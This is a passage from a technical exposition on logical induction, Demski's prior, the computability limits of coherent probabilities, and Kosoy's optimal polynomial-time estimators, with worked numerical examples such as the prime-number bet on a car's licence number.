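Garrabrant and colleagues call their algorithm "theoretically interesting but ultimately impractical". It finds each day's prices by brute force. If the fund traded only 100 sentences and the algorithm tried prices in steps of one cent, it would have about 10^200 lists of prices to try. Checking the budgets can require comparing all 2^100, or about 10^30, combinations of truth values. Allowing only traders that need, say, n² steps would make the algorithm faster, but it would also miss more patterns.

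A faster computer would not remove the other delay, the time the prices take to become good. No program can take an arbitrary sentence and compute a deadline by which the price will be within 1/4 of its limit. With such a program, we could run the market until the deadline and check whether the price was above 1/2. This would separate theorems from refutable sentences, which no computable method can do, by the argument about Demski's prior.

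The construction does limit how much each trader can earn. The fund never gains more than $1, and its other members never lose more than $2 in total, so trader k with a budget of b dollars can gain at most 3 · 2^(k+b) dollars. For trader 20 with a budget of $1, that is about $6.3 million. If it buys one share at a time and gains at least 10 cents on each, it can profit from the same mispricing up to about 63 million times. A trader that reinvested its profits would reach the limit in fewer trades.

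Even this does not bound the number of wrong prices, because the trader makes one purchase and then waits for a proof. If the proof of sentence n takes until day 2^n, the waits grow as fast as those between EvOp's tests, and the market can misprice every sentence between purchases without losing anything to this trader.

Another theorem shows that a logical inductor remains a logical inductor if one replaces its prices on finitely many days with arbitrary numbers, so the criterion requires little on any particular day. The objection that Garrabrant and colleagues raised against the early estimates of Demski's prior therefore applies to their own market too. They add a guarantee about sentence n on day n, for all large enough n. A method that only waits for proofs can't satisfy it, because the proofs may come much later than day n. But the guarantee doesn't specify how large n must be, so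 it doesn't support the price of any single conjecture today.

### Which parts are computable

It would be misleading to say that Solomonoff induction is uncomputable and logical induction is computable. Both have a version that a program can run and an ideal version that a program can only approach:

| Method | A program can compute | Only limit-computable |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Solomonoff induction | Time-limited versions, such as the speed prior | The predictions of M |
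| Demski's prior | The estimate after t passes | The prior itself |
| Logical induction | The prices on day n | The limiting prices P_∞ |

The limiting prices can't be computable, because no coherent assignment over arithmetic is. *At the Edge of Putnam's Program* (Mercier, Lopez-Wild and Spiegel, 2026) proves that no program can even approach such an assignment from below. A program that approached every P(φ) from below would also approach P(not φ) from below. Since the two add up to 1, this would give upper bounds that converge to P(φ), making P computable.

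Mercier and colleagues consider a probability that is only limit-computable useless in practice, because no finite computation can show how close the estimate is. They contrast it with large-sample statistics, where scientists trust a limit theorem because they also know how fast the estimates converge. They would like a computable function that is not logically omniscient but still learns logically, for example by accepting B once it has learned A and "A implies B". The daily prices of a logical inductor come close to this, since they are computable and satisfy such relations in the long run, but the complaint about missing convergence rates applies to them too.

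Putnam's diagonal argument also applies to the daily prices. Let bit n be 1 if the market's price for "bit n is 1" on day n is below 50 cents, and 0 otherwise. Garrabrant and colleagues prove that the price of such self-referring sentences converges to 50 cents, so the market keeps losing about one bit per sentence forever. This doesn't contradict the theorem on early belief, because determining which of these sentences are true takes as long as running the market, which is longer than any efficient trader can run.

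The methods differ mainly in how they combine their programs. M weighs complete hypotheses by their success on all the data, while in a market, programs compete sentence by sentence. Kusum narrows even this difference by translating betting strategies into hypotheses. If a strategy could profit from a bias in the predictor's probabilities, one can build a hypothesis that shifts those probabilities slightly in the profitable direction. This hypothesis belongs to the predictor's own class, so dominance limits how much better it can do than the predictor, and the average bias must vanish.

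It follows that Kusum's predictor is calibrated on every sequence. If it gives infinitely many bits a probability close to 0.8, the share of 1s among them comes arbitrarily close to 0.8. The corresponding theorem for logical inductors is weaker. If the share of true sentences among those priced near 80 cents converges, it converges to about 80%, but if it does not converge, it only has to return to that value again and again. The difference arises because a market may have to price a million sentences before the first answer is available, as with the large groups of claims about one digit, whereas Kusum's predictor receives each bit before it predicts the next. Garrabrant and colleagues prove full convergence for logical inductors only on selections of sentences where a fast program can find each answer before the next price is due.

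### The best guess a fast program can make

Logical induction guarantees good prices in the long run but doesn't define the best probability computable in a given amount of time. *Optimal Polynomial-Time Estimators* (Kosoy, 2016) starts from the question of how to define that probability.

The opening example is a bet about the number on a passing car, 7614829. A friend offers ten to one that the number is composite. One can see at once that it is odd and not divisible by 3 or 5. The prime number theorem then gives a probability of about 1/ln(7614829) · 2 · 3/2 · 5/4, or 24%, that it is prime. (Kosoy rounds the first factor and gets 22%.) The bet is worth taking, since it breaks even at a probability of 1 in 11. The number turns out to be 271 × 28,099, but the estimate was still reasonable for someone with a few seconds to think.

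To make this precise, Kosoy averages over many questions instead of judging one. For each size k, questions x come from some probability distribution, and each has a correct answer f(x), which is 0 or 1. A polynomial-time program P is an optimal estimator if every other polynomial-time program Q satisfies

average of (P(x) − f(x))² ≤ average of (Q(x) − f(x))² + ε(k),

where ε(k) shrinks faster than 1/k, 1/k², 1/k³ and every other power. The function ε may depend on Q, but P must be the same for all rivals.

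Suppose 30% of the answers are 1 and no fast program can find any further regularity. Then always answering 0.3 is an optimal estimator. Its average squared error is 0.21, compared with 0.25 for always answering 0.5. Kosoy proves a result of this kind for the constant 1/2, assuming that one-way functions exist. These functions are easy to compute but hard to reverse, and for some of them, no fast program can guess a certain bit of the input from the output better than by tossing a coin.

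The definition limits how much a fast program can earn by trading at the estimator's prices. Let P(x) be the price of a share that pays $1 if f(x) = 1, and let a fast program buy S(x) shares, where S(x) is between −1 and 1. If its average profit is c, then P + c · S has an average squared error at least c² lower than that of P. So if no fast program can reduce the error by more than ε, none can earn more than √ε per question on average. With ε = 0.0001, the limit is one cent.

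From a condition of this type, Kosoy derives counterparts of the usual laws of probability. If A and B are mutually exclusive, adding their estimators gives an estimator for "A or B". Dividing the estimator for "A and B" by the one for B gives an estimator for A given B, if B isn't too rare. If fast programs can't detect any dependence between A and B, multiplying their estimators gives an estimator for "A and B". Optimal estimators are also calibrated, under some conditions on the resources they may use.

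### Uniqueness and existence

Optimal estimators are unique up to small differences. If P and Q are both optimal, a third program can output their average. Its squared error is the mean of their two errors minus a quarter of the average of (P − Q)². Because P and Q are optimal, this error can't be more than ε below either of theirs, so the average of (P − Q)² is at most 4ε.

It is harder to settle whether an optimal estimator exists. Kosoy proves two general theorems, both with a larger error term than the one above. Any improvement from a polynomial increase in resources would fall within this error term.

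One theorem covers every problem but lets the program use advice, a short string that depends only on the size of the question and that nobody has to compute. The advice contains the best program below a certain length for questions of that size. The theorem therefore proves that the estimator exists without giving a way to find it.

The other theorem is constructive, but it needs a sampler, which is a fast program that generates random questions together with their answers, or with estimates that are right on average. For example, the question might be whether the second-to-last binary digit of a large number's smaller prime factor is 1. Answering this for a given number may require factoring it, but a sampler can choose two primes first, multiply them, and read the answer off the smaller one.

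For a length limit ℓ, the estimator then generates ℓ⁴ example questions with answers, runs every program of up to ℓ bits on them for a fixed time, and answers the real question with the program that had the smallest total squared error. With ℓ = 10, it compares at most 2,047 programs on 10,000 examples. The limit ℓ can grow only logarithmically with the question's size, because each extra bit doubles the number of programs.

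### Irreducible patterns and bounded Solomonoff induction

An irreducible pattern with probability p resembles a problem for which the constant p is an optimal estimator. Suppose 30% of the answers are 1, but a fast program W can pick out a tenth of the questions, and 50% of the answers to those are 1. Then the sentences don't form an irreducible pattern, and 0.3 isn't optimal, because answering 0.5 on W's selection reduces the average squared error by 0.1 · 0.2², or 0.004. The two definitions average over different things. An irreducible pattern is one infinite list of sentences, and the frequency of 1s must stay near p along the list for every such selection, with an error that shrinks at a set rate. An optimal estimator is evaluated on a new random question at each size and may be wrong about any particular one.

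Kosoy has also used optimal estimators to define a bounded form of Solomonoff induction. The theorem about samplers shows how such a definition can work. The sampler draws a random program, with shorter ones more likely, and runs it for a limited time. The first part of the output is the question, and the next bit is the answer. The estimator for this problem is a fast approximation to the best prediction under a time-limited universal prior.

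Uniqueness then gives optimal estimators some of the agreement that Neth found missing among approximations to M. Two optimal estimators for the same sampler have an average squared difference of at most about 4ε. A program of ℓ bits supplies a fraction of about 2^−ℓ of the questions, so on its data the average squared difference is at most about 2^ℓ · 4ε. With ℓ = 20 and ε = 10^−9, this bound is about 0.004, or a root-mean-square difference of about 0.065 in the probabilities. The result doesn't cover estimators for samplers built on different universal machines.

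Applying the method to theorems is more difficult. Kosoy deliberately avoids assigning probabilities to arbitrary sentences of logic, because a bet on such a sentence may have no deadline. One can test the number on the car for primality in a known amount of time, but the claim that no odd perfect number exists might never be settled, and the continuum hypothesis is independent of ZFC. Sampling is a problem even for sentences that have proofs. A program can generate random proofs and record what they prove, but the resulting examples favour sentences with short proofs, and the frequency of truth among those may differ from the frequency among sentences that are still undecided.
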